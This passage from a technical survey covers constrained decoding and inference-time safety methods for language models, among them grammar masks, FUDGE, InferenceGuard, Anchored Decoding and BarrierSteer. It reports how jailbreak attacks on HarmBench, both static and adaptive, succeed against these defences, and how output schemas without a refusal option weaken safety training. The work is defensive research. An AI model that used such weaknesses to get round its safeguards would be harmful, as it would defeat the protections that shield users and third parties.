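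Adaptive rejection sampling usually requires far fewer tests than computing a full mask. The software draws a token from the model's unmasked probabilities and tests only that one. If the token fails, the software removes it and draws again from the rest. This yields the same distribution as a full mask, so it doesn't remove the distortion by itself. But the failed draws also help estimate how much probability the mask would have removed, and sequential Monte Carlo can use that estimate as a weight.

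### The dispute over reasoning

None of this shows how often masking leads to wrong answers in practice. Researchers have mostly studied this by testing whether models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that requiring a strict output format can make a model's answers less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B got 75% right in free text, 65% when asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed the JSON fields. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy more. On classification tasks, however, a strict format often did no harm and sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses in JSON mode, a setting that makes the model return JSON.

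Some of the losses had simple causes. In another task, which required joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before doing any reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% on GSM8K when the prompt prescribed the fields. But Tam and colleagues report that 60% of its JSON answers on that benchmark failed to parse, so much of that drop may be unrelated to reasoning.

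In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the Outlines engine, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the structured and unstructured tests had used different prompts. One prompt for JSON mode told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of their recorded free-text responses, Kurt found a score of 35% when using a strict text pattern to extract the answers, 57% with their extractor and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

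Kurt then reran the last-letter task on Llama-3-8B with a better prompt that included a worked example in JSON. With that prompt, the model got 73% right without enforcement and 77% with it. Kurt has a commercial interest in the result and tested one model, but the criticism of the prompts is convincing.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced these results independently and then tested GPT-4o-mini. The model did about equally well in free text and JSON on GSM8K and the last-letter task. It scored 93% in free text and 66% with an enforced schema on a task that required tracking objects through a series of swaps, with three examples in the prompt. Most of that loss seems to come from the JSON format rather than from masking, because the model scored only 70% when it produced JSON through function calling, which Castillo distinguishes from constrained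 decoding.

### Room to reason

Banerjee and colleagues give a theoretical reason why some formats prevent reasoning. Suppose a model has to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, and the grammar allows only "0" or "1". The model must answer with its first token, which it computes in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however large the graph is. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, such a computation can't solve the problem for graphs of every size. If the model can first write out intermediate steps, each new token adds another pass through the layers, and suitable models can then solve the problem.

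The proof covers any grammar with a finite set of permitted answers, such as the 51 doses, but not grammars that allow infinitely many outputs. The limit comes from the lack of space for reasoning, so a prompt that got the model to answer with only "0" or "1" would have the same effect without a mask.

One remedy, CRANE, changes the grammar from "answer" to "reasoning, then answer". The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, such as "<<". The mask then applies until the closing marker, after which the model can write freely again. On a test of symbolic mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29% right with a mask from the start, 29% with free reasoning and no mask, and 38% with CRANE. But CRANE gives a weaker guarantee of valid syntax, because the mask doesn't apply to an answer written without the opening marker. In the test, 94% of CRANE's answers were syntactically valid, compared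 with 99% under the full mask.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the mask by comparing free text with a prompt that requested a format, and then adding masking to the same prompt. Across six open models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Effects were statistically significant in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, with 36 showing a significant effect from the prompt alone and 3 from masking alone. More faithful sampling could recover at most the loss from masking, which is the smaller of the two.

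Some failures are much more severe than the average. When OpenAI's service enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points, compared with 3 points when the prompt asked for XML. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault specific to that model. Other recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy from formatting.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that the same Haiku model's accuracy on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark fell from 89% with free reasoning to 53% when the prompt asked for detailed JSON. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%. Fan attributes Haiku's loss largely to answers that hit the token limit. The schema required separate fields for the known values, the approach and the verified steps, which may explain why Lee and colleagues saw no such drop. Haiku scored 82% when it reasoned in free text and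 then converted its solution to JSON.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. They found that masking matched or improved accuracy, and they attribute the accuracy losses in earlier work mostly to differences in prompts and output formats.

Nguyen and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show how much the format matters. With masking, the model scored 2% on the last-letter task when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Kurt had got 77% from JSON on the same task and model, but with an example in the prompt, which Nguyen and colleagues left out here.

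They also separated format constraints, which only enforce the syntax, from validity constraints, which use knowledge about the answer. When Llama-3-8B reasoned freely before answering, it scored 53.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced JSON. When the mask also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%, which is their headline gain of "up to 17.4%" in percentage points. In one typical case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". The four-letter limit allowed only one more letter after "aad", and the constrained answer was "aady".

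Gains this large are the exception. Qwen3.5-27B, which made fewer such slips, improved only from 93.9% to 95.7%. Some gains also reflect strict scoring. Gemma-2-9B went from 0% to 87% on GSM8K in JSON mainly because almost none of its unmasked responses met the format. Nguyen and colleagues counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code-block markings, even though many programs would accept it that way.

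### Why a valid answer never becomes less likely

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why a mask that permits the right answer shouldn't lower accuracy. Let Y be an answer made of the tokens s_1 to s_T. Without a mask, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(Y) = p(s_1) × p(s_2) × … × p(s_T),

where each factor depends on the prompt, the reasoning and the tokens already written. At step t, the mask leaves a total probability of Z_t, and the software divides the probability of each permitted token by it. If the constraint permits Y, all its tokens survive, and the new probability is

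P_masked(Y) = [p(s_1)/Z_1] × … × [p(s_T)/Z_T] = P(Y)/Z, where Z = Z_1 × … × Z_T.

Each Z_t is a sum of probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and neither can Z. Dividing by Z therefore raises the probability of Y if the mask removes any token with nonzero probability along the path to Y, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In the earlier dose-field example, the model wrote "5" with probability 0.40 and then ended the number with probability 0.70, so without a mask it entered 5 mg 28% of the time. The tokens allowed by the masks had a total probability of 0.60 at the first step and 0.95 at the second. Dividing 0.28 by 0.60 × 0.95 gives the 49% rate found earlier with the masks.

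The proof assumes that the model has finished its reasoning and that the mask affects only the answer. If the mask also covers the reasoning, it may remove good lines of thought as well as bad ones, which could help or hurt overall. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On competition mathematics, this raised the accuracy of some models but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from 62% to 56%.

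The proof also assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer. This assumption fails for the note that gives no dose, because a numbers-only field rules out "unknown". It can also fail over trivial details, such as a space or a code-block marker that the prompt allows but the schema doesn't.

If the software always takes the top token, a mask that permits the model's exact text can't change it. Ray's calendar test seems to contradict the result, since enforcement cut accuracy by almost half even though every entry was already valid. A loss that large suggests that the enforced grammar was narrower than the validity check, perhaps in spacing or field order, or that something else differed between the two runs.

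### Two baselines

Masking can never make a valid answer less likely than it would be with no constraint, which is the comparison Nguyen and colleagues make. But it can badly distort the model's choices relative to the true conditional. In the example with A and B, masking raises the valid A answer from 0.9% to 90% and leaves the B answer at 10%, while under the true conditional B would have 91.7%.

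The right comparison for masking depends on what the receiving program would otherwise do with an invalid answer. If it would reject the answer and give up, masking does no harm, because when B is right, the user gets it 10% of the time either way. If the program could ask again until it got a valid answer, the user would get B 92% of the time, after about nine drafts on average. Masking avoids those extra drafts but, when B is right, gives the wrong answer far more often. If A is right, masking takes fewer drafts and is also more accurate.

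### Harmful answers in a valid format

The same formula applies to any output Y that fits the grammar, even if Y is wrong or harmful. In the dose field, the model wrote 50 mg, a valid but possibly dangerous entry, 10% of the time without a mask (assuming it always stopped after "50"). The mask raised this to 18%. It also makes the right dose more likely, for the same reason.

A format rule doesn't make harmful content rarer if that content fits the format. For example, a JSON field that allows any string can hold dangerous advice as easily as safe advice. Masking helps when the rule itself excludes the harmful output, as a lower maximum dose or a short list of permitted actions can.

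Banning particular words is a weak way to control what a model says, because it can often express the same meaning in other words. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" while the mask allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Enjoyable" and "Unfavorable". Qwen3-4B still conveyed the right judgement 83% of the time, compared with 93% with the normal labels. They consider this promising for content filters, since the model remains useful when some words are banned. The result also suggests that banning words may leave a harmful message largely intact.

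A mask can also remove a safe response. If a schema has no place for a refusal, the model can't properly refuse a request it would have declined in free text, and the mask shifts the probability of refusing to the outputs the schema allows. Researchers have found that output constraints can weaken the effects of a model's safety training.

A schema should therefore leave room for a refusal. For example, a dose form could begin with a status field that accepts "dose", "unknown" or "declined" and require a number only after "dose". The status should come first because the mask allows only a number once the model reaches the number field. The prompt should also explain the options. Otherwise, a model that normally refuses with "I'm sorry" may give "declined" very little probability, and a mask can only rescale the model's probabilities. Finally, the receiving program has to accept "declined"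 as a valid result and not automatically retry until it gets a number.

### Choices for the practitioner

For any task that takes some working out, the model should reason in free text before masking starts. Switching the mask on partway through a single response adds the fewest tokens. Nguyen and colleagues switch it on when the model produces its end token, which is more robust than waiting for a special marker that the model may fail to write. This added fewer than 15 tokens per response in their tests. A second call can also convert the reasoning into the required format, which works well but nearly doubles the number of tokens. If the reasoning has to go inside the JSON, its field should come before the answer field.

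The limit on output length has to cover both the reasoning and the answer. The guarantee doesn't extend to the free text, so the software should pass on only the constrained answer.

The constraint on the answer should include whatever the task reliably implies, such as four letters for four names or a whole number for a count of patients. It should also permit every form the developer would accept as correct. Simple masking is a sensible default for a short answer that follows free reasoning. The slower sampling methods make more sense when the model must write a long text under the constraint and the mask often removes most of the probability.

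Developers should test the mask by switching it on and off while keeping the prompt, expected format and answer-extraction method the same. A separate comparison with a free-text prompt will show how the format itself affects accuracy. If accuracy drops only when the mask is on, developers should first check whether the schema forbids correct output.

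## Reweighting tokens when the bound is a matter of degree

No grammar separates harmful text from harmless text, so software can't build an exact mask for a bound like "not harmful". It can still estimate how likely a partial answer is to end up harmful, and use that estimate to make risky tokens less likely without forbidding them.

### The rule from Bayes' theorem

Let a be the event that the finished text is safe, and let x_1 to x_i be the tokens up to position i. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the next token among only those texts that end safely:

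P(x_i | x_1…x_(i−1), a) = P(x_i | x_1…x_(i−1)) × P(a | x_1…x_i) / P(a | x_1…x_(i−1)).

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second is the chance that the text ends safely once it contains that token. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the software can ignore it, multiply the two factors and renormalise.

Suppose a patient asks about a missed dose, and the model starts its reply with "Take" with probability 0.6 or "Ask" with probability 0.4. Replies that start with "Take" end safely half the time, and replies that start with "Ask" do so 95% of the time. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of a safe ending gives 0.30 for "Take" and 0.38 for "Ask". Dividing each by their sum, 0.68, gives new probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. If the model then writes the rest without further reweighting, the chance of an unsafe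 reply falls from 32% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) to 25%.

Applying the rule at every token does much more. When the software multiplies the steps together, each denominator cancels the safety factor from the step before, which leaves

P(text | a) = P(text) × P(a | text) / P(a | prompt).

For a finished text, P(a | text) is 1 if the text is safe and 0 if it isn't. With exact estimates, the chance of an unsafe reply would therefore be zero, and replies would follow the model's true distribution conditioned on safety, like the one conditioned on valid syntax in the discussion of masking.

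Any unsafe text that remains comes from errors in the estimates. Suppose the last token completes an unsafe reply with probability 0.3 and a safe one with probability 0.7, and a classifier estimates their chances of being safe as 0.1 and 0.9 when the true values are 0 and 1. After reweighting, the unsafe reply still appears 4.5% of the time (0.03 out of 0.66). Reasonable reviewers also disagree about some texts. If P(a | text) is the share of reviewers who would call a text safe, even perfect reweighting makes disputed texts rarer but does not eliminate them.

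### How the methods developed

Yang and Klein (2021) turned the rule into a practical method in *FUDGE*. They train a small classifier on labelled texts, cutting each text off at every possible point and giving every fragment the label of the whole. The classifier learns to predict the finished text's label from the text so far. To save time, it scores only the language model's 200 most probable tokens at each step.

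In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. The model alone never succeeded, a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44%. In one line, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". FUDGE looked ahead and put "pretty" before "clear", which could otherwise have come too early.

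Where a mask is possible, reweighting is a poor substitute. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't fully guarantee the desired quality, because the classifier is approximate and the software considers only 200 candidate tokens. They also point out that a hard constraint could score perfectly on the couplets, since software can check metre and rhyme word by word.

Later methods mostly changed where the weights come from. DExperts (2021) uses two additional language models, an expert and an anti-expert, and favours tokens that are more probable under the expert than under the anti-expert. PREADD (2023) uses only the original model, running it with and without an instruction in front of the text. It takes the difference d that the instruction makes to each token's log-probability and adds αd to the log-probability without the instruction. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary prompting, a larger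 α strengthens the instruction, and a negative α pushes the text away from it.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a "prefix scorer" to predict the expected reward of a finished text from its beginning. If the reward is 1 for safe text and 0 for unsafe text, the expected reward is the chance that the finished text will be safe. According to the paper, FUDGE's classifier can do the same job if its training texts come from the model that the developer wants to control. This condition matters because the reweighting rule uses the chance that this particular model will finish safely, and another model might continue the same opening quite differently. SafeDecoding (2024) uses safety-aware decoding to defend against jailbreaks.

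### A safety budget for the whole response

Reweighting lowers the chance of harm without setting a limit on it. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to set a limit by giving every response a fixed safety budget, d. A language model trained to score harmfulness, called the cost model, scores each token, and the total must not exceed d.

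Their method, InferenceGuard, records the remaining budget as part of the state, next to the prompt and the text so far. If z_t is the balance before token t and c_t is the token's cost, the new balance is

z_(t+1) = (z_t − c_t) / γ, with z_0 = d.

The discount factor γ makes later costs count slightly less. It was 0.999 in the experiments, so the balance is close to what remains after simply subtracting each cost. Once the balance reaches zero, the response receives an infinite penalty, or a very large one in practice. The system then looks for the most helpful response that avoids the penalty.

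A limit on each response is stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose the budget is 10, and a model's responses have a cost of 0 nine times in ten and 100 the rest of the time. The average cost is 10, but one response in ten is far over budget. In probability theory, "almost surely" means with probability 1, so here the probability that a response exceeds the budget is zero.

If over-budget responses had any positive probability, their infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected cost never produces them. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, that the system has found it, and that token costs are never negative, so a response's total cost can't fall as it gets longer.

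The algorithm only approximates that policy. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the 32 best that still have budget left, and repeats. If none qualifies, it samples again while avoiding the tokens that failed at each position. After two rounds it continues with the candidates it has, even if all are over budget. An optional "critic", a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, takes the model's internal state as input and predicts whether the budget will last and how helpful the finished response will be.

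Ji and colleagues tested the method with a budget of 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts that includes many requests for harmful help. They compared it with two versions of best-of-N, which generates N complete responses and keeps the best one. One version subtracted a penalty proportional to the safety cost, and the other used the budget rule. The table shows results for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3.

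| Model and method | Responses within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no control | 29% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best of 500, proportional penalty | 52% | 145 |
| Alpaca, best of 500, budget rule | 66% | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 88% | 65 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91% | 71 |
| Beaver, no control | 76% | 1.2 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 39 |

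In the two best-of-500 rows, the proportional penalty achieved a lower average cost than the budget rule (−1.27 against 0.42) but kept fewer responses within budget. A proportional penalty lets a response's high helpfulness offset its harm, and it also favors making already safe responses safer.

InferenceGuard greatly improved both models, but 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget, so the practical search falls far short of the ideal policy's "almost surely" guarantee. Beaver's 100% is better evidence, but even if it covers all 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in a thousand. The method also made responses take more than 30 times as long.

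The same cost model guided the search and scored the results. A harmful response that the model wrongly scores as low-cost would pass both steps, so the figures measure how well InferenceGuard satisfies the cost model and don't provide independent evidence of safety. A method can also satisfy the cost model without giving useful answers. ARGS, another method in the comparison, which picks one token at a time, kept 98% of Beaver's responses within budget when the cost model guided it, but its average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and many of its answers were short, garbled fragments.

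Ji and colleagues consider it natural to assume that costs are never negative, but this is also doubtful. Several of the average costs they report are below zero, so their cost model evidently gives some negative scores. Unless the software counts those as zero, negative scores early in a response can offset later costs. An opening that scores −5 would leave a budget of 15 for the rest of the response. Ji and colleagues also left jailbreaks, and whether the guarantee holds against them, to future work.

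### Staying close to a safer model

A developer without a trustworthy cost model may still have a second language model that is safe in the relevant respect. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to stop a more capable one from reproducing copyrighted books. The capable "risky" model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, may have been trained on such books, while the "safe" model, TinyComma 1.8B, was trained only on openly licensed text. The method generates text as close as possible to the risky model's output while limiting how far it strays from the safe model's.

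He and colleagues mainly measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes y, it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)).

This is how much more probable p makes a text than q does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over text drawn from p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The developer chooses a budget K for the whole response, and the distribution of responses must stay within K nats of the safe model's.

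Solving this for whole responses at once is not feasible, so the software solves it one token at a time. This works because the divergence between two distributions over texts equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If no step exceeds its allowance k_t and the allowances add up to at most K, the whole response stays within budget. The best choice at each step is a weighted geometric mean of the two models,

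p*(y) ∝ p_safe(y)^(λ/(1+λ)) × p_risky(y)^(1/(1+λ)),

where the software picks the smallest λ, zero or above, that satisfies the allowance. If the two models are already close enough, λ is zero and the risky model writes alone.

Suppose the risky model has memorised a sentence and gives the next word a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives that word 0.10. An allowance of 0.1 nats lets the probability rise only to about 0.26, and 1 nat lets it rise to about 0.69. With 2.3 nats, it can reach the risky model's full 0.99.

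Two refinements control when the software uses the budget. When the models agree, a step uses little of its allowance, and the software saves the remainder for later. The software also gives some prompts a "prefix debt" before generation starts. It compares the probabilities the two models assign to each token of the prompt, and averages the five largest gaps where the risky model's probability is higher. Large gaps suggest that the risky model has memorised the passage. With a debt of 3 nats and an allowance of 0.5 nats per token, the safe model would write the first six tokens alone. This helps because copying mostly begins early in a response, as He and colleagues found.

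The tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels and six measures of overlap, such as the longest run of copied words. The combined score is 0% if the output copies as much as the risky model and 100% if it copies as little as the safe one. The table compares methods at settings that scored at least 75%, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model. Factual accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. A language model rated fluency.

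| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, which takes common words from the small model | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

Anchored Decoding also did best with the five other model pairs tested, and it ran only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone. Telling the models not to reproduce copyrighted text barely reduced copying, and slightly increased it with Qwen 2.5 72B.

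These are good results for a method that needs no retraining of the risky model. But a score of 75% leaves up to a quarter of the excess copying in place, and because the score is relative, it doesn't show how many passages were still copied word for word. The method also can't distinguish a memorised passage from a rare fact that only the larger model has learned, since both make the models disagree, so it may suppress useful knowledge. It also doesn't protect against faults that the safe model shares. TinyComma is a reasonable anchor for avoiding copied novels, but a model that gets nine in ten claims wrong would be a very poor anchor for drug doses.

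### What a divergence budget buys

The guarantee limits a distance between distributions, whereas developers usually want to know how likely a particular bad event is. The one can be worked out from the other. If the safe model produces the event with probability q, a KL budget of K allows any probability p that satisfies

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

For an event that the safe model produces once in a million responses, a budget of 1 nat allows p to reach about 9.5%. The limit is so loose because KL divergence is an average over responses, so a system can match the safe model in nine responses out of ten and use the whole budget on the tenth.

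He and colleagues also describe a version that uses the maximum divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio p(y)/q(y) over all possible outputs. With a budget of K, no output or event can be more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. At each step, the software scales up the risky model's probabilities and caps each token at e^(k_t) times its probability under the safe model. With a budget of 1 nat, the one-in-a-million event stays below three in a million.

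| Budget for the whole response | Highest probability, KL | Highest probability, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 nats | 41% | 148 in a million |
| 20 nats | No limit | No limit |

The last row matters most in practice. He and colleagues tried allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token on responses of up to 200 tokens, so K ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. Even the tightest of these settings gives no guarantee about a one-in-a-million event.

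The guarantee is stronger for long passages because the safe model is extremely unlikely to produce them by chance. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the safe model gives each a probability of about 5%, or 3 nats per token, so the whole passage has a probability of e^(−150). If the passage comes at the end of a response, when the full budget may be available, a KL budget of 20 nats limits its probability to about 14%, and a maximum-divergence budget of 20 nats limits it to e^(−130). But with a budget of 1 nat per token, K is 200, which exceeds the passage's 150 nats, so neither version limits its probability. At settings like that, the evidence that the method works comes from the measured drop in copying rather than from the theorem.

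He and colleagues prefer the KL version because copyright disputes depend on substantial similarity, and they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive for them. In their tests, the maximum-divergence version gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. The maximum-divergence version is better suited to cases where a single occurrence is enough to cause harm, as with a leaked password or instructions for taking a lethal dose. To keep the probability of a one-in-a-million event below one in ten thousand, a developer would need a maximum-divergence budget of at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, for the whole response. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.023 nats per token, less than a quarter of the smallest allowance in the tests. The KL version would need a total budget of about 0.0004 nats, so the more capable model could contribute almost nothing.

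## Keeping the model's internal state inside a learned safe region

Reweighting acts on the last thing a model computes, its token probabilities. A developer who runs the model on their own hardware can also act earlier, on the hidden states. The aim is to learn which hidden states tend to accompany harmful text, draw a boundary around the others, and correct any state that crosses it before the model picks its next token. The procedure has three steps:

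1. Run the model on responses that people or a classifier have labelled safe or unsafe, and record the hidden states at one layer.
2. Train a function to separate the two groups. The line where its verdict changes is the constraint surface.
3. While the model writes, apply the function to each new hidden state. If the state is outside the safe region, or about to leave it, replace it with a nearby state and let the remaining layers continue from there.

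The function that checks the model's internal state also determines how to correct it, so the function's shape matters as well as its accuracy. A classifier that only blocks text makes no such correction.

### Flat walls

Chen and colleagues' Safety Polytope is a safe region with flat walls. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a list of features f(h). Each wall k has a direction φ_k and a threshold ξ_k, and a state counts as safe if φ_k·f(h) ≤ ξ_k for every wall.

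Training penalises points that lie on the wrong side of a wall, or on the right side by less than a margin κ. A safe example pays a penalty at every wall it violates:

Σ_k max(0, κ + φ_k·f(h) − ξ_k).

An unsafe example pays only at the one wall z that the algorithm assigns to it:

max(0, κ − φ_z·f(h) + ξ_z).

It makes sense to treat safe and unsafe texts differently, because breaking a single rule makes a text unsafe. Another penalty pushes most features to zero, since a single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. The walls of the safe region came to specialise in different kinds of harm, even though the texts were labelled only as safe or unsafe.

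Because of the encoder, there is no simple formula for the nearest safe state. Each time a state falls outside the safe region, the software searches for the nearest safe one by gradient descent, a series of small improving steps.

If the safe region has a single linear boundary, applied directly to the hidden state h, there is a formula for the nearest safe point. When φ·h exceeds ξ, the software subtracts (φ·h − ξ)φ/‖φ‖² from h. For φ = (1, 0) and ξ = 1, the state (1.1, 0.1) becomes (1, 0.1). This caps the activation in one direction and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If a developer had a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters the model can play, they could use a cap along it to stabilise the model's persona. The persona could still change in ways that direction doesn't capture.

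The polytope's flat walls may not be the right shape for the safe region. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network of similar size, whose boundary can curve. It classified test examples more accurately than the polytope on all three models they tested, by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Uehara and colleagues studied how many walls the safe region needs and whether they should be flat. Their classifiers each cover one of 14 kinds of harm. On Qwen2-1.5B, with walls that started in random directions, the best number ranged from 5 to 25. Many walls were redundant because they pointed in nearly the same direction as others.

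They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, mostly zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Two walls now gave the best result for 10 of the 14 categories on Qwen2-1.5B and for 12 of 14 on Qwen3.5-9B. A check with fewer walls takes less compute and is easier to inspect, but it is sometimes less accurate. For content about child abuse, accuracy on the smaller model was 83% with two walls, against 93% with the best randomly started set. They had no results for randomly started walls on the larger model, so the reduction in walls is less certain there.

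The cone-shaped boundaries are for harmful states that cluster around one direction. Each cone has a tip a, a central axis φ of length 1 and an opening angle θ, measured from the axis. A feature vector z counts as unsafe if it lies inside:

(z − a)·φ > ‖z − a‖ cos θ.

The cone becomes a flat boundary at θ = 90°, and simple training tended to push it there. When the axis is badly aimed, a wide cone fits better, and a wide cone gives little information about how to improve the axis. Uehara and colleagues therefore trained the axis first, then the angle, then both together. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, this schedule reached at least 93% accuracy in every category, whereas a two-step schedule fell as low as 54%. They didn't steer the model with any of these boundaries, so it is unknown whether the better-fitting shapes also produce better corrections.

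### Slowing down near the boundary

Projection moves a state back into the safe region only after it has left. Control engineers often prefer a barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach the region's boundary.

Let b(h) be positive inside the safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. If the state takes a small step u, b changes by about ∇b(h)·u, where the gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction in which b rises fastest. The barrier condition is

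∇b(h)·u ≥ −α·b(h), or equivalently ∇b(h)·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0.

A step may therefore reduce the safety value b by at most a fraction α. Afterward, b is at least about (1 − α)·b(h), which is positive if α is below 1. If the state changes continuously, any positive α works, because b can't decay faster than e^(−αt).

Suppose the model's own next step would be u₀. The controller should pick the permitted step closest to it. If u₀ already meets the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise the shortest correction runs along the gradient, because moving sideways would make the correction longer without raising b. Writing u = u₀ + λ∇b(h) and solving for the λ that just meets the condition gives

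λ = −(∇b(h)·u₀ + α·b(h)) / ‖∇b(h)‖².

Suppose the state has two coordinates and the safe region has a boundary at h₁ = 1, so that b(h) = 1 − h₁ and its gradient is (−1, 0). The current state is (0.8, 0), where b is 0.2, and α is 0.5. The model's proposed next step is (0.3, 0.1), which would move the state to (1.1, 0.1), outside the safe region.

The condition requires −u₁ ≥ −0.5 × 0.2, so the first coordinate may rise by at most 0.1. The formula gives λ = −(−0.3 + 0.1)/1 = 0.2, and the corrected step is (0.3, 0.1) + 0.2 × (−1, 0) = (0.1, 0.1). The state moves to (0.9, 0.1), which is still inside the safe region. If the model keeps stepping towards the wall, the first coordinate can rise by at most 0.05 on the next step, then 0.025, and so on. The correction leaves the second coordinate unchanged because the wall limits only the first.

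### From the textbook condition to a language model

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to text generation. Its method, BarrierSteer, reads the hidden state at layer 20 for each new token and treats the difference from the previous token's state as one step in time. It normally uses four barriers, each a small neural network with a curved boundary. Training requires every barrier to be positive on safe states and at least one to be clearly negative on unsafe states.

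The labels are coarse because a classifier labels each response as a whole, and every token's hidden state gets that label. This yields about 2.75 million labelled states per model. If a harmful answer opens with "Sure, here is", the states for those words are labelled unsafe too. Tran and colleagues defend this by arguing that a hidden state summarises the request and the text so far, not just the current word. The labels may help the barrier detect harmful answers early, but they could also make it flag harmless answers that begin in a similar way.

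BarrierSteer also departs from the textbook rule by correcting a state only after it has left the safe region, and by evaluating b at that new state instead of the previous one. In the worked example, the model would first reach (1.1, 0.1), where b is −0.1. The rule then requires the first coordinate of the step to be at most −0.05, so BarrierSteer replaces the state with (0.75, 0.1). It would not correct a step that ended at (0.99, 0.1), just inside the wall.

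One correction may not return the state to the safe region. If the previous state was already outside, at (1.4, 0), and the new one is at (1.5, 0), the rule with α = 0.5 moves the new state to (1.15, 0), closer but still unsafe. With curved boundaries, the gradient also predicts the effect of a large step less reliably.

To combine several barriers, BarrierSteer merges them into one smooth function:

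B(h) = −(1/κ) × ln(Σ_k e^(−κ·b_k(h))).

B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so a state with B ≥ 0 satisfies every barrier. The setting κ (unrelated to the training margin above) determines how closely B follows the smallest value. If two barriers have values of 0.2 and 0.5, κ = 10 gives B = 0.195, just below the minimum. With κ = 1, B is −0.35, so the state counts as unsafe under the merged function even though it satisfies both barriers.

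With one merged function, the correction is a short calculation that took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for the polytope method with 100 search steps. A full set of responses took 39 seconds with the merged function, 102 seconds with the polytope method, and 35 seconds without any control.

### What BarrierSteer achieved

Tran and colleagues tested four models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with standard methods for disguising them. They trained the barriers on 320 requests and tested them on 80 others. Nine of the ten attack types were static, meaning their prompts were prepared in advance. The training data included these nine types, but with different requests. The tenth attack was not in the training data and adapted its prompts to the defended model. The table shows how often attacks produced harmful text.

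| Model | Static: no control | Static: polytope | Static: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no control | Adaptive: polytope | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

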